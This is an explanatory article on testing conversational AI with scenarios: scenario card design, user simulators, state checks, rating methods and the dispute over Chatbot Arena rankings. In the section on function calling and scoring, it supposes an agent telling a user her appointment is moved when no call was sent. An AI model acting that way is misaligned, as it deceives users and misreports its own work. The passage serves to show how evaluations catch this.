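# Scenario-based tests of conversational AI: open chat, goal-oriented dialogue and function calling

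## What a test scenario is, and the three kinds of conversation

Conversational AI is software that people talk or type to, such as a chat assistant, a voice assistant in a kitchen speaker or a bank's automated phone line. A conversational agent is any such system, whether it only talks or can also operate other software. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce the next words of a conversation. A turn is one message from either the user or the agent.

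Evaluators test these agents by having a person, a fixed script or a second language model (a user simulator) play the user. The player often works from a scenario, a written description of a situation, usually with a goal and sometimes with steps to follow. A scenario can be as short as "You have a dental appointment on Tuesday, you can no longer make it, get it moved." The text given to the player is called the scenario card.

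Some agents also act by making function calls. A function call is a structured message that the agent sends to software instead of to the user. It contains the name of an operation and the values that the operation needs. In a test, the software is normally a simulated service, such as the calendar of an invented clinic with invented patients, so that the agent's actions don't affect real bookings.

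### Why a conversation is harder to test than an answer

A grader can write the answer to a quiz question in advance, but this works badly for a conversation because each turn depends on the ones before. If an agent mistakes Tuesday for Thursday in its first reply, the rest of the conversation builds on that mistake until the user notices. Two trials (a trial is one complete run of one task) can start from the same scenario and have little in common by the fifth message.

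In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models do when the user gives an instruction in pieces. They took 600 tasks that models normally receive as one complete instruction, from writing Python functions to school arithmetic, and split each into pieces. In one task, the first message asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and later messages add how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt. A small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models, scores were on average 39 percent lower than with the complete instruction. When models received the same pieces together in one bulleted list, they kept about 95 percent of their original score, so splitting and rewording the instructions explains little of the drop.

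Most of the drop came from inconsistency. A model's best runs got only 16 percent worse, but the gap between its good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A tester can therefore learn very little about the agent from a single trial. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average drop shrank only to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026).

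Researchers still disagree about why models lose their way. Laban and colleagues observed that models tend to offer a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own earlier answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that last part directly in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then they picked 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7 percent of these conversations at least one replacement raised the final score. Some of these gains are probably luck, because each conversation got several attempts, but a control on one model, Qwen3-14B, showed gains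 beyond those from simply rerunning the conversation. A few particular replies seem to cause the harm.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss in performance to a misunderstanding between the user and the model. The simulated user in these tests never objects to a wrong guess but moves on to the next piece of information, and the model proceeds as if the guess had been approved. Adding a second model that rewrites the user's messages as one explicit instruction before the agent answers recovered much of the loss. They also claim that bigger models cannot help because the missing information is absent from the conversation. That is hard to reconcile with the set-up, because the user has supplied every piece by the last message, and models get nearly full marks when given the same pieces in a single list. But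 their point about the user who never objects still holds, and it applies to any test in which the user follows a script.

People using a model can do worse than the model does alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Some participants could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024), while a control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. Participants who used these models named one in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, worse than the control group.

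In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, partly because users left out information. Of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 opened with an incomplete description. Even when a model made a correct suggestion, many users did not include it in their final answer. Bean and colleagues could not say whether newer models would narrow the gap with real users or only do better on medical exams. Either way, a test that gives the agent the full scenario text measures something different from a test in which a person has to convey it.

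### One appointment, three tests

In an invented example, Nadia Brandt has a dental check-up on Tuesday at 10:00. Her employer has just changed the rota, and she now works until 15:00 every day that week. Her dentist has two free slots left, Wednesday at 11:00 and Thursday at 16:30.

In an **open chat**, the user has no assigned goal. Whoever plays Nadia is told to talk about anything she likes for ten minutes. She may grumble about the rota and mention the dentist, and the agent may suggest ringing the practice, ask what she is dreading about the check-up, or follow her when she changes the subject to football. There is no single correct reply, and the conversation can go well without the appointment being moved or even mentioned.

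In a **goal-oriented dialogue**, the user is trying to achieve something by talking. Nadia's card now tells her to find a new time this week that she can make. The agent's instructions list the free slots, but it has no access to the calendar. A good agent finds out that she works until 15:00 and settles on Thursday, while a poor one offers Wednesday and takes a hesitant "I suppose" for a yes. Nothing outside the conversation changes in either case. This card has one right ending, which the evaluator can write into an answer key, the reference a test uses to score the conversation. Many goals have no single right ending. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) asked some participants to plan a week of meals and exercise for losing weight, and many different plans would do.

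In **function calling**, the agent has to act by issuing calls to software. Nadia's card stays the same, but the agent is now connected to a simulated version of the practice's booking software. It might first send `find_appointment(patient="Nadia Brandt")` and get back a record with the number 412, then look up the free slots, agree a time with her and send `move_appointment(id=412, new_time="Thursday 16:30")`. Afterwards a program does a state check, comparing the calendar with the answer key. Record 412 should be on Thursday at 16:30, Tuesday at 10:00 should be free again, and nobody else's appointment should have moved. The agent may also have to obey a policy, the written rules of the business, which might require it to ask for a date of birth before changing anything.

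Function calling adds ways to fail that conversation alone does not have. The agent can tell Nadia that everything is settled without having sent the function call. It can also book Thursday without cancelling Tuesday, so she has two appointments and will miss one.

Goal-oriented dialogue and function calling are both older than the distinction between them. Both tend to be called "task-oriented" dialogue in older writing, and a 1990s timetable system already queried a database while it talked. The distinction matters for testing because when a function call changes a record, the evaluator can check the record as well as the words. Gan and colleagues used all three formats in a study of voice agents, in which 776 people each had one conversation of up to ten minutes with one of seven models. They gave open chat 20 percent of the conversations and the other two formats 40 percent each, because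 they wanted mostly structured tasks that they could evaluate.

### Who decides how it went

A score can come from an automatic checker, the user or an outside judge. The checker is a program that compares a concrete result, such as the state of the calendar or the time the two sides agreed on, with the answer key. The user rates their satisfaction on a fixed scale at the end of the conversation. The outside judge is a person or another language model that reads the transcript later. Any of the three can judge task success, meaning whether the user's goal was reached, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one judged it.

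Suppose the agent tells Nadia that her appointment is now on Thursday but has sent no call to move it. Nadia has no reason to doubt this and gives the conversation top marks, but it fails the state check. A judge would probably pass it after seeing only the transcript, but not after also seeing the log of calls. If the agent instead moves the appointment correctly after asking Nadia to confirm her surname four times, the conversation passes the state check but leaves her dissatisfied.

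Such disagreements occur in real data. In the function-calling conversations of Gan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview completed 55.7 percent of the steps that a program could verify, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni completed 36.6 percent. Yet users rated Qwen3-Omni slightly higher, at 3.73 out of 6 against 3.52. With about 45 conversations per model, that difference in ratings could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude only that a 19-point lead in completed steps did not come with a visible lead in satisfaction.

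The two measures had a correlation of 0.87 across all seven models. However, a panel on the participants' screens showed which of the required calls had gone through, so their ratings were not independent of the checker. Without the panel, the correlation might well have been lower.

Open chat has no state to check, and even when a conversation has a goal, there is no settled way to judge it as a whole. How to measure whether a conversation succeeded from start to finish, including whether the agent stayed helpful and coherent throughout, is an open problem according to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025).

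### Where the three formats come from

Assigned tasks go back to the spoken dialogue systems of the 1990s, many of which answered questions about trains. Danieli and Gerbino's *Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System* describes trials from March and May 1993 in which 35 people consulted an Italian railway timetable by telephone. Pictures showed each caller which two cities to ask about and which facts to collect. Two experts reviewed the logs and the callers filled in a questionnaire, so the trials already combined outside judgment with users' opinions.

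Albesano, Baggia and colleagues reported a larger trial of a successor system in *Dialogos* in 1996. It collected 1,363 calls from 493 people, and 71.7 percent succeeded. The rate rises to 84.4 percent without the failures that the evaluators blamed on the caller, which shows how much a result can depend on the evaluators' judgment.

A year later, Walker, Litman and colleagues argued in *PARADISE* that a list of approved replies makes a bad answer key for dialogue because it favours one way of conducting the conversation. They compared two train timetable agents. One confirmed every detail and took 23 utterances, while the other took 10, but both found the caller the 8 p.m. train from Torino to Milano. Their key therefore recorded only the information the two sides had to exchange (the cities, the part of the day and the departure time) and allowed any way of exchanging it. A modern state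 check works on much the same principle.

The Alexa Prize, a university competition that Amazon launched in 2016, brought testing by free chat to a very large public. When someone asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to chat, it connected them to a randomly chosen competing program without naming it. The user was then asked to rate, from one to five stars, how they felt about speaking with the program again (*On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, 2018). Amazon also trained annotators, who rated around 15,000 of the conversations on five measures, including whether a reply made sense and whether it stayed on topic (*Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*, 2018).

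Function calling in its present form dates from 2023, when OpenAI began letting developers describe functions to its language models and get structured calls back. Tests of the skill followed, including the widely used Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Laban and colleagues split up its tasks for their experiment, and Gan and colleagues turned its third version into 40 scenarios for people to act out by voice, five of which involve managing a calendar.

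## How a scenario card is written

Participants in Gan and colleagues' voice-assistant study read a card before they started talking, and the card stayed on the left of their screen until the conversation ended. The study had one kind of card for each of the three formats, and together the cards contain most of the fields that card writers use.

The open chat card, titled "Random Chat", describes almost no scenario. It contains one instruction, to have "a free-flowing conversation about any topics that interest you", and a reminder of the ten-minute limit.

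One goal-oriented card is titled "Planning a Healthy Week for Weight Loss". Its two-sentence description of the situation says that the participant wants to lose weight, mainly around the belly, and to help digestion, and is looking for an easy week of meals and workouts with calorie counts, plus a juice recipe. The card then lists five "conversation goals" for the participant: explain why they want to lose weight, talk about the foods and exercise they enjoy or avoid, outline the seven-day meal plan, put together a quick workout, and get some tips for staying motivated. A closing line describes the goals as a guide and invites the participant to explore other topics.

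The function-calling card is the longest. The participant plays Alex, who has a username and password and has just been to the food festival FoodFest2025. Alex's goal is to share the experience and engage with the community online. The card lists five numbered steps: post a tweet with only the hashtag #food2025, check for new tweets from people Alex follows, retweet a new one about the festival, search for the hashtag, and like the posts that come up. According to a note on the card, the simulated network already contains users and posts, which the participant has to discover.

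### Field by field

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents with a language model that plays the customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The cards for this model leave much less to improvisation than Gan's, which are for people.

The **title** mainly orients the player during the conversation. It matters a little more afterwards, because Gan's participants saw it again at the top of the page where they rated the assistant.

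The **identity** field is necessary when the agent has to find the user in a database. The weight-loss card has no such field because people more or less play themselves, but Alex can't log in without a password. In τ²-Bench's shop, the policy requires the agent to identify every customer by email address, or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. The card for one customer, Ivan Hernandez, gives his name, user ID and postcode but says he doesn't remember his email address, so an agent that asks only for the email will get stuck.

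Some cards also describe the player's temperament. Barres and colleagues randomly gave each phone-company task one of three settings: no description, a patient 41-year-old office administrator who handles ordinary phone functions with ease, or a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and worries that a restart will delete precious photos. This lets a tester compare how an agent does with easy and difficult callers, though with 114 tasks the comparison is rough.

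The **situation** gives the player a reason to talk. A player who has only the request "a seven-day meal plan" can read it out but has nothing to add when the agent asks a question. Around 2000, Pia Borlund developed a similar idea for testing search systems. Her simulated work tasks give participants a short cover story about how a person came to need some information and what problem it should solve. Participants then choose their own search words and judge the results against the story. She advised researchers to pick situations that participants can recognise from their own lives.

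That advice is hard to follow when the system under test has a narrow subject. Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2024), in *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*, tested three chat systems that answer questions about business travel, with participants who put their own familiarity with business travel at 1.9 out of 5. Their solution lay in the **goal** field. They wrote three kinds of goal and gave every participant one of each:

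- An open goal covers a general topic, such as finding out how to book a business trip.
- An easy goal has one specific answer that is the same for everybody, such as whether a traveller can claim a taxi.
- A hard goal has an answer that depends on the traveller's own case, such as how much accommodation money is due for a trip to France when the traveller plans to stay with a brother.

Vanderlyn and colleagues had every participant start with the open goal, to introduce them to the subject, and finish with the hard one. This order is considerate to participants, but it confounds difficulty with practice. People who did well on hard goals may have done so because they had already learned how to talk to the system.

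The **details** come next, and τ²-Bench splits them into two fields, known info and unknown info. Sophia Silva, one of its airline customers, knows her name and user ID. She wants to fly from Chicago to Philadelphia on 26 May, on the same flight she took on 10 May, but her card lists the flight number as unknown. The agent therefore has to find it in her bookings, which makes the task test much more than it would if the card gave the number.

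No card covers everything, so the writer also needs a rule for questions it leaves open. Mosig, Mehri and Kober (2020) collected 5,820 conversations for *STAR*, with one paid crowd worker as the user and another as the assistant. In their training quiz, the correct answer for a user who lacked a detail was to make something up. For the longer conversations, they also told users to stick to any names on the card, since the assistant might have only a limited set of places and airlines. Barres and colleagues chose the opposite rule. Their simulated customer must treat anything absent from the card as unknown, and if it cannot continue without the missing fact, it sends a marker that ends the conversation as out of scope.

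The rule matters for scoring. In one conversation that Vanderlyn and colleagues published, the goal is to find out how reimbursement works for a research semester with family. The system asks how long the semester will last, and the participant replies "1 month", which appears nowhere in the goal. This caused no problem there, but if the answer key had been written for a six-month stay that the goal never mentioned, a correct reply could have been marked wrong.

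**Steps** list, in order, what the player should do, and **notes** prevent misunderstandings that the writer can foresee. Without the note on the festival card, a participant might well assume that Alex has to invent the other visitors.

Writers most easily forget the field that covers **what to do if the agent refuses**. Ivan's card has a chain of fallbacks. He first asks when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel one item, an air purifier. If the agent can't do that, he asks to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. The shop's policy doesn't let the agent cancel a single item in a pending order, and refunds go to the original payment method. So unless Ivan paid with a gift card, the order should stay unchanged. Without these fallbacks, the player would have to decide whether to accept the ordinary refund, and two runs of the same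 task could end differently even if the agent made no mistakes.

A card for a language model also needs a condition for stopping. On one card, phone customer John Smith considers his problem solved when his phone's status bar shows a signal. On another, he has slow mobile data and stops only when a speed test shows excellent speed.

### How Gan's team made its cards

Gan and colleagues built their goal-oriented cards from real conversations in two public collections: LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a website where visitors try out and compare chatbots, and WildChat, which contains people's ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4.1, with a few examples in its prompt, rewrote suitable conversations as a title, two or three sentences of context and three to five goals, each a natural stage of the discussion. The team rejected any conversation that needed specialist knowledge, pictures or outside tools, or that had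 sensitive content. Each collection yielded 500 candidates. A second model, o4-mini, then improved them and checked that an ordinary participant could hold the conversation by voice alone.

This method uses topics that people really bring to chatbots. However, the rejection rules, though sensible for a study with volunteers from the general public, remove much of what makes real requests difficult. The source conversations were also typed, and a week of meals with calorie counts is easy to skim on a screen but tiresome to listen to. Some of the complaints about long-winded assistants in that study may come from cards like this one. The study also had only about 310 goal-oriented conversations to spread over the cards. Unless the second filter was very strict, most cards can't have come up more than once, so some models may have been given easier cards than others by chance.

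The 40 function-calling scenarios adapted from the Berkeley leaderboard cover eight domains, from travel booking (eight tasks) and file operations (seven) to smart-home control (one). The participant sees only the card. Each task also has the starting contents of the simulated system, the functions the agent can call, the actions that must happen, the operations that count as violations, and the final state. Hiding the violations from the participant makes sense, because avoiding them is the agent's job.

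### Four choices and what they cost

The goals on the weight-loss card are milestones. Gan and colleagues describe them as helping to keep the conversation going, and a participant who skips one has not failed. This suits a ten-minute chat but leaves little to measure. If the agent produced a good meal plan but the two never discussed motivation, nobody could tell from the card alone whether the conversation succeeded.

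A scenario card can instead set small, strict requirements. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Twin*, a study of 20 Korean adults who practised spoken English by role-play with an AI. In one of the six role-plays, the learner phones a Thai restaurant about a surprise birthday dinner and has four tasks, each of which is either done or not: book a table for six on Saturday at seven, ask about a private room, ask about bringing a cake from outside, and ask about parking. Park and colleagues preferred set goals to open topics so that every learner faced comparable challenges and could concentrate on speaking English without worrying about what to say next.

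Their set-up would not work as a test of the agent, though, because the instructions for the AI playing the restaurant included the learner's goals and told it to steer gently towards them without stating them. This is good for teaching, but an evaluator testing whether an agent can find out what a caller needs has to keep the card from the agent.

The card's writer must also choose whether to state an outcome or list the steps. With the five steps on the festival card, every participant asks for nearly the same function calls, and a program can check them one by one. But this leaves the planning to the participant, and the agent only has to carry out one command after another. The study also paid a one-dollar bonus for completing the task, which gave participants a good reason to follow the list.

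In the other kind of card, the customer, John Smith, wants his phone signal back but doesn't know how to get it. The agent has to work out that airplane mode is on and the SIM card has come loose, then talk him through both repairs. This tests far more of the agent's abilities, but the simulated customer must not jump ahead. Barres and colleagues therefore let the customer use the phone only when the agent asks, and only one action at a time.

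The writer also has to decide how many endings are acceptable. Sophia's card rules out nearly every alternative. She wants no other flight. She is bringing a second passenger, whose name and date of birth are on the card, and wants an aisle seat and a middle seat together in economy. She will pay up to $500, using one travel certificate and nothing else. If the price is higher, but not otherwise, she drops the second passenger. She has no bags and wants no insurance. The airline's policy requires the agent to ask about details such as insurance and the type of trip, so the writer has put an answer to each required question on the card.

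A program can therefore compare Sophia's booking with a single correct one. But few real customers arrive with every preference settled, as she does. The card can specify less if the evaluator can describe success as a condition. The phone-company tasks check only the final condition, such as whether John has service, so any way of reaching it passes.

Finally, Gan's cards don't specify how much the user should reveal at a time, so a participant can read out the entire weight-loss situation at once. The simulated customers in τ²-Bench must give out information bit by bit, and only when the agent asks for it. The simulated users in Laban's experiments also revealed information in pieces, but whether or not the model had asked. Real people reveal information in a less orderly way than any of these, as the medical conversations of Bean and colleagues showed.

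Mosig and colleagues made the user's information change mid-conversation without relying on the acting skills of the worker who played the user. The worker received extra messages from a "System bot" that the assistant could not see, and could not reveal a change too early because they did not know about it until the message arrived. Some messages were vague, such as an instruction to tell a joke or make small talk. Others were specific, such as a change of mind about the size of an apartment or the side its balcony should face. A third kind described an event, such as a text from the user's hotel saying that a water pipe had broken and it couldn't accommodate them that night. The team generated most of the messages from templates with blanks for the details, so workers almost never saw the same set twice.

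In one of the resulting conversations, the user asks for a room at the Hilton, switches to the Old Town Inn on a friend's advice, switches again to the Shadyside Inn and then moves the dates because of a wedding in London. The new dates are full and the user gives up. Users in *STAR* had a vocabulary 3.6 times as large as in MultiWOZ, an older collection of the same kind. Part of the difference comes from *STAR* covering nearly twice as many domains, and Mosig and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the messages. Changing requests make the answer key harder to write, because it has to follow only the last version of the request.

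### When players repeat the card

A word that someone has just read comes to mind more easily than its alternatives, an effect psychologists call priming. In a scenario test, participants therefore give the agent the card writer's phrasing instead of their own. In the research-semester conversation, the participant opened with "my family are coming with me, how do i get reimbursed for research semester", which is close to the wording of the goal.

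In the early 1990s, Dybkjaer, Bernsen and Dybkjaer were designing a spoken system for booking flights. Its speech recogniser could handle about 500 word forms, so they needed to learn which words people would use. *Knowledge acquisition for a constrained speech system using WoZ* describes how they collected conversations in which a person played the computer. In the last three rounds, 23 people held 107 conversations from 28 scenarios and used only 165 different words, not counting numbers, dates and destinations. However, participants tended to copy their phrasing from the scenarios, so some of the vocabulary came from the researchers. The paper recommends scenarios that give only an abstract frame and force people to be inventive.

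Pictures are another remedy. Dybkjær and Bernsen later gave participants a time of day either in writing, such as "at 7:20", or as a picture of a clock. *Comparing Priming Effects of Visual and Textual Task Representations*, by Ehrenbrink and Hillmann, reports that the written version primed 74.5 percent of the answers on average.

Ehrenbrink and Hillmann then tried pictures on a wider range of requests. They showed German speakers photos of household objects and had them type a voice command for each of 13 tasks. One group read the task as a sentence under the photo, and the other saw a second photo of the same object in its new state, such as a lamp that is off in one picture and on in the next. After removing unusable answers, they had 166 participants. On average, reading the task raised the share of people who used its word for the object by 25 percentage points and the share who used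 its action word by 8. The photo-only group used nearly seven different names per object, compared with fewer than five in the other group.

The priming effect varied widely between objects. When the sentence contained the word "Rollo" for a roller blind that had to be closed, 82 percent of people used it, against 34 percent of those who saw only photos. For the fan, the two groups hardly differed (61 and 60 percent). A card writer can't easily predict which words players will repeat. The experiment used single typed commands, and priming may fade over a long conversation, once the player has heard the agent's own words.

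Pictures work for times, places and objects. Ehrenbrink and Hillmann mention an earlier restaurant test in which the outline of Italy stood for Italian food. Ivan's chain of fallbacks and Sophia's price limit are much harder to draw.

Park and colleagues addressed priming by giving learners the context and goals in Korean and having them speak in English, so there was no English text to copy. Korean cards can convey anything that words can express, including refusals, but they require bilingual participants. Whether they reduce priming is untested, since all 20 learners had them.

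Language models also copy the card's wording, so τ²-Bench instructs its simulated customer to paraphrase it. That changes the phrasing, but the customer still has only the facts the writer thought relevant, while real callers bring up many others.

### From a vague request to a card

The one-line scenario from the start of the previous section, "You have a dental appointment on Tuesday, you can no longer make it, get it moved", is about as much as an evaluator usually gets from a colleague who wants to know whether the booking agent works. Here is a fuller card for Nadia Brandt, with the agent connected to the practice's simulated calendar:

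- Title: The new rota
- You are: Nadia Brandt, born 14 March 1988.
- Situation: You are due at the dentist on Tuesday at 10:00 for a check-up. Your employer has just changed the rota, and you now work until 15:00 every day this week.
- Goal: See the dentist this week without missing any work.
- You do not know: which times the dentist has free.
- While you talk: Keep your working hours to yourself until the agent asks when you are free or suggests a time that you can't make.
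- If the agent finds nothing: Don't accept a time next week. Tell the agent that you will ring the practice yourself.
- Stop when: the agent has told you your new time, or you have told the agent that you will ring.

The original line's main fault is that any free slot satisfies it. With Nadia's new hours on the card, only Thursday at 16:30 fits. The writer left an hour and a half between the end of her shift and the slot because a slot at 15:00 would leave it unclear whether she had time to travel. If the practice also had a free slot on Friday afternoon, the writer would have to accept either slot or give Nadia a preference, such as the earliest day.

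The card includes the patient's date of birth because the practice's policy may require the agent to ask for it. It leaves out her record number, 412, because no patient would know it and looking it up is part of the agent's task.

The goal describes an outcome and avoids the words "move", "reschedule" and "appointment", so Nadia has to use her own words. A list of steps (ask for another time, turn down Wednesday, accept Thursday) would have left the agent with nothing to work out.

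Nadia does not volunteer her working hours, so a good agent has to ask about them. An agent that offers Wednesday without asking can still recover, because she will object. Liu and colleagues criticised tests in which the user never objects. An evaluator who wants to reward agents for asking first can count the unsuitable offers.

The instruction for failure has Nadia hang up rather than settle for a slot next week. If the agent overlooked Thursday and she accepted the later slot, the transcript would read like a success, and a judge might pass it. If she hangs up, Tuesday at 10:00 stays in the calendar and the state check fails, as it should. She ends the call based on what the agent tells her because she can't see the calendar.

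The hidden part of the scenario needs as much care as the card. The answer key in the previous section requires record 412 to show the new time. An agent that cancels record 412 and makes a new booking for Thursday would fail, even though Nadia gets what she wanted. A better key would require her to have exactly one appointment, at the right time, whatever its record number.

Writers often miss flaws in a scenario card until they watch a conversation go wrong. Barres and colleagues ran a simulated conversation for each task and let reviewers correct mistakes by either side so that the conversation could finish. They then revised instructions that had too little detail, were too restrictive or allowed more than one solution.

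## Open chat and how it is scored

In an open chat the user has to choose a topic, and most people pick an easy one. Skantze and Doğruöz argued in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (2023) that asking people to chat about anything leads to a very narrow kind of conversation, because two strangers with no shared history or activity have little to talk about. Given the open-chat card, Nadia Brandt is more likely to ask about a film than to bring up her rota, and an agent that would have mishandled her appointment may do very well on films.

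The conversations also differ much more than they would with a detailed card. If one agent gets a chat about football and the next gets one about a divorce, the gap between their scores may come from the topics. Assigning users to agents at random balances the topics, but only over many conversations. Gan and colleagues had about 155 open chats for seven models, or about 22 each. Their ratings varied so much that each model's average is uncertain by roughly half a point either way on a six-point scale, more than the gap between any two neighbouring models in their overall ranking.

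Open chat has no answer key, so the score has to come from someone's opinion of the conversation or from counting faults a reader can recognise, such as an agent contradicting itself.

### Ratings on a scale

The simplest method is to ask the user for a numerical rating at the end of the chat. Its main weakness is that people use scales differently. Suppose one person rates three agents 6, 6 and 5, and another rates the same agents 4, 4 and 3. They agree about which agent is worst, but an agent rated only by the first person would score two points higher than if only the second had rated it. If each person rates several agents, the evaluator can remove this difference by subtracting each person's average from their ratings.

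Participants in Gan's study rated only one conversation each, so this correction was impossible. The rating page included instructions meant to make people use the scale in the same way: 3 and 4 were for typical performance, 6 was for outstanding experiences, and most ratings should fall between 2 and 5. These instructions probably spread the scores out, which helps when comparing models within the study, but they also mean the averages can't be compared with those from a study that gave no such instructions.

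Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, showed that more careful methods can make ratings more stable. Each crowd worker talked to several chatbots and rated them on sliders from 0 to 100. One chatbot was deliberately degraded so that the researchers could detect workers who weren't paying attention. They then adjusted the scores for each worker's rating habits. When they repeated the whole experiment, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.969.

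A repeatable score can still be hard to interpret, since "good" can mean several things. For *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (See et al., 2019), people chatted with 28 versions of a chatbot and scored each on eight qualities. The best versions came close to human partners on how enjoyable they were to talk to, but no version came close on how human it seemed. A single overall rating would have combined these two qualities.

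Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Words* that people who rate a conversation at the end also tend to weigh its final moments too heavily and to soften criticism out of politeness. They tried to avoid both biases by predicting the rating from the user's voice. Using acoustic features such as loudness and pitch variation, their classifier sorted conversations into positive, neutral and negative with about 76 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for guessing. But they had only 147 recordings from 49 people, and in describing the test they don't mention keeping each speaker's recordings together in either the training or the test set, so the classifier may have done better because it had heard the same voices in training.

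### Choosing between two replies

In a side-by-side comparison, the user sends one message, gets replies from two anonymous agents and picks the better one. Because the same person judges both replies to the same message, the person's strictness and the topic's difficulty matter much less. However, the evaluator learns only which reply won, not why it won or whether either reply was good.

To turn many such votes into a ranking, evaluators mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each agent a strength *s* and assumes that agent A beats agent B with probability *s*<sub>A</sub> / (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>). Leaderboards usually express strength as a rating *R*, where *s* = 10<sup>R/400</sup>, and the formula becomes:

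$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If one agent is rated 1300 and another 1200, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. The higher-rated agent should then win about 64 of 100 comparisons, because 1/(1 + 10^−0.25) is about 0.64. The prediction depends only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 500 points to every agent's rating would not change it.

A program takes the votes and finds the ratings that would have made them most likely. If A won 64 of 100 comparisons with B, and B won 64 of 100 with C, the program places A 200 points above C and predicts that A would beat C 76 percent of the time, even without any direct comparisons between them.

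These ratings need a lot of votes to be precise. If the only evidence is that A won 64 of 100 comparisons, A's true lead could plausibly be about 30 to 175 points. With 640 wins out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 80 to 120.

The method also rests on assumptions, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three. The comparisons must be a fair sample of what each agent does, every agent must be linked to every other through some chain of comparisons, and preferences must be transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C). The last is an idealisation, because users might well prefer a witty agent to a thorough one, the thorough one to a brief one and the brief one to the witty one, and no set of ratings can represent this cycle.

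Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in May 2023 and is now called Arena, made the method famous. Visitors type whatever they like and vote between two unnamed models. They aren't assigned a goal, though many presumably have their own. The operators, then called LMArena, reported over 3 million votes by May 2025 (LMArena, 2025). The current figure is more than 82 million (Arena, 2026).

Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into a comparison partway through. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two biases in these votes. People favoured the reply on the left, and they favoured a model from the same company as the one they had been talking to, perhaps because its reply matched the style of what came before. Since May 2026, Arena has included a term for each bias in the Bradley-Terry calculation, so that a win counts for less when the bias favoured the winner,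 but this does not correct for biases that nobody has looked for.

### The dispute over Arena's scores

Singh and colleagues challenged the assumption of fair sampling, using data on two million comparisons and 243 models. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site under made-up names, then published only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it launched Llama 4. The team notes that several of its members work at Cohere, whose models also compete on the leaderboard.

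Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company submits ten identical versions with a true rating of 1200, and the measured ratings are typically off by about 10 points. The highest of the ten will average about 1215. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B to the real site. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four models from other companies or labs scored between them.

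LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error of the two scores overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is right, because a 17-point lead means winning about 52 of 100 comparisons, and two noisy measurements of the same thing will often differ by that much. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company can exploit that noise by submitting many versions and keeping the best. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, had the same complaint about LMArena's first public reaction, writing that it skipped the point he found most interesting, the quiet withdrawal of all the lower scores.

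*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates how much the practice adds to a score, and reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions to differ, and the two figures somewhat support that objection. LMArena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. That seems the right order of magnitude for luck alone, and it corresponds to fewer than two extra wins in 100.

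Companies submit different versions of a model, though, not identical copies. Singh and colleagues also entered two different late versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena considers it legitimate to pick the better of two such versions, because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. The two sides disagree mainly about this, because the version that wins the most votes on Arena may not be the best one for anything else. In April 2025, a special version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did well on Arena. Willison (2025) quotes the operators' statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference".

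Singh and colleagues also tested whether a developer can train a model specifically for the site. When they raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from none to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and that a language model judges the answers, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. That objection is fair, but the result still suggests that what people type into an open chat box is predictable enough to train for.

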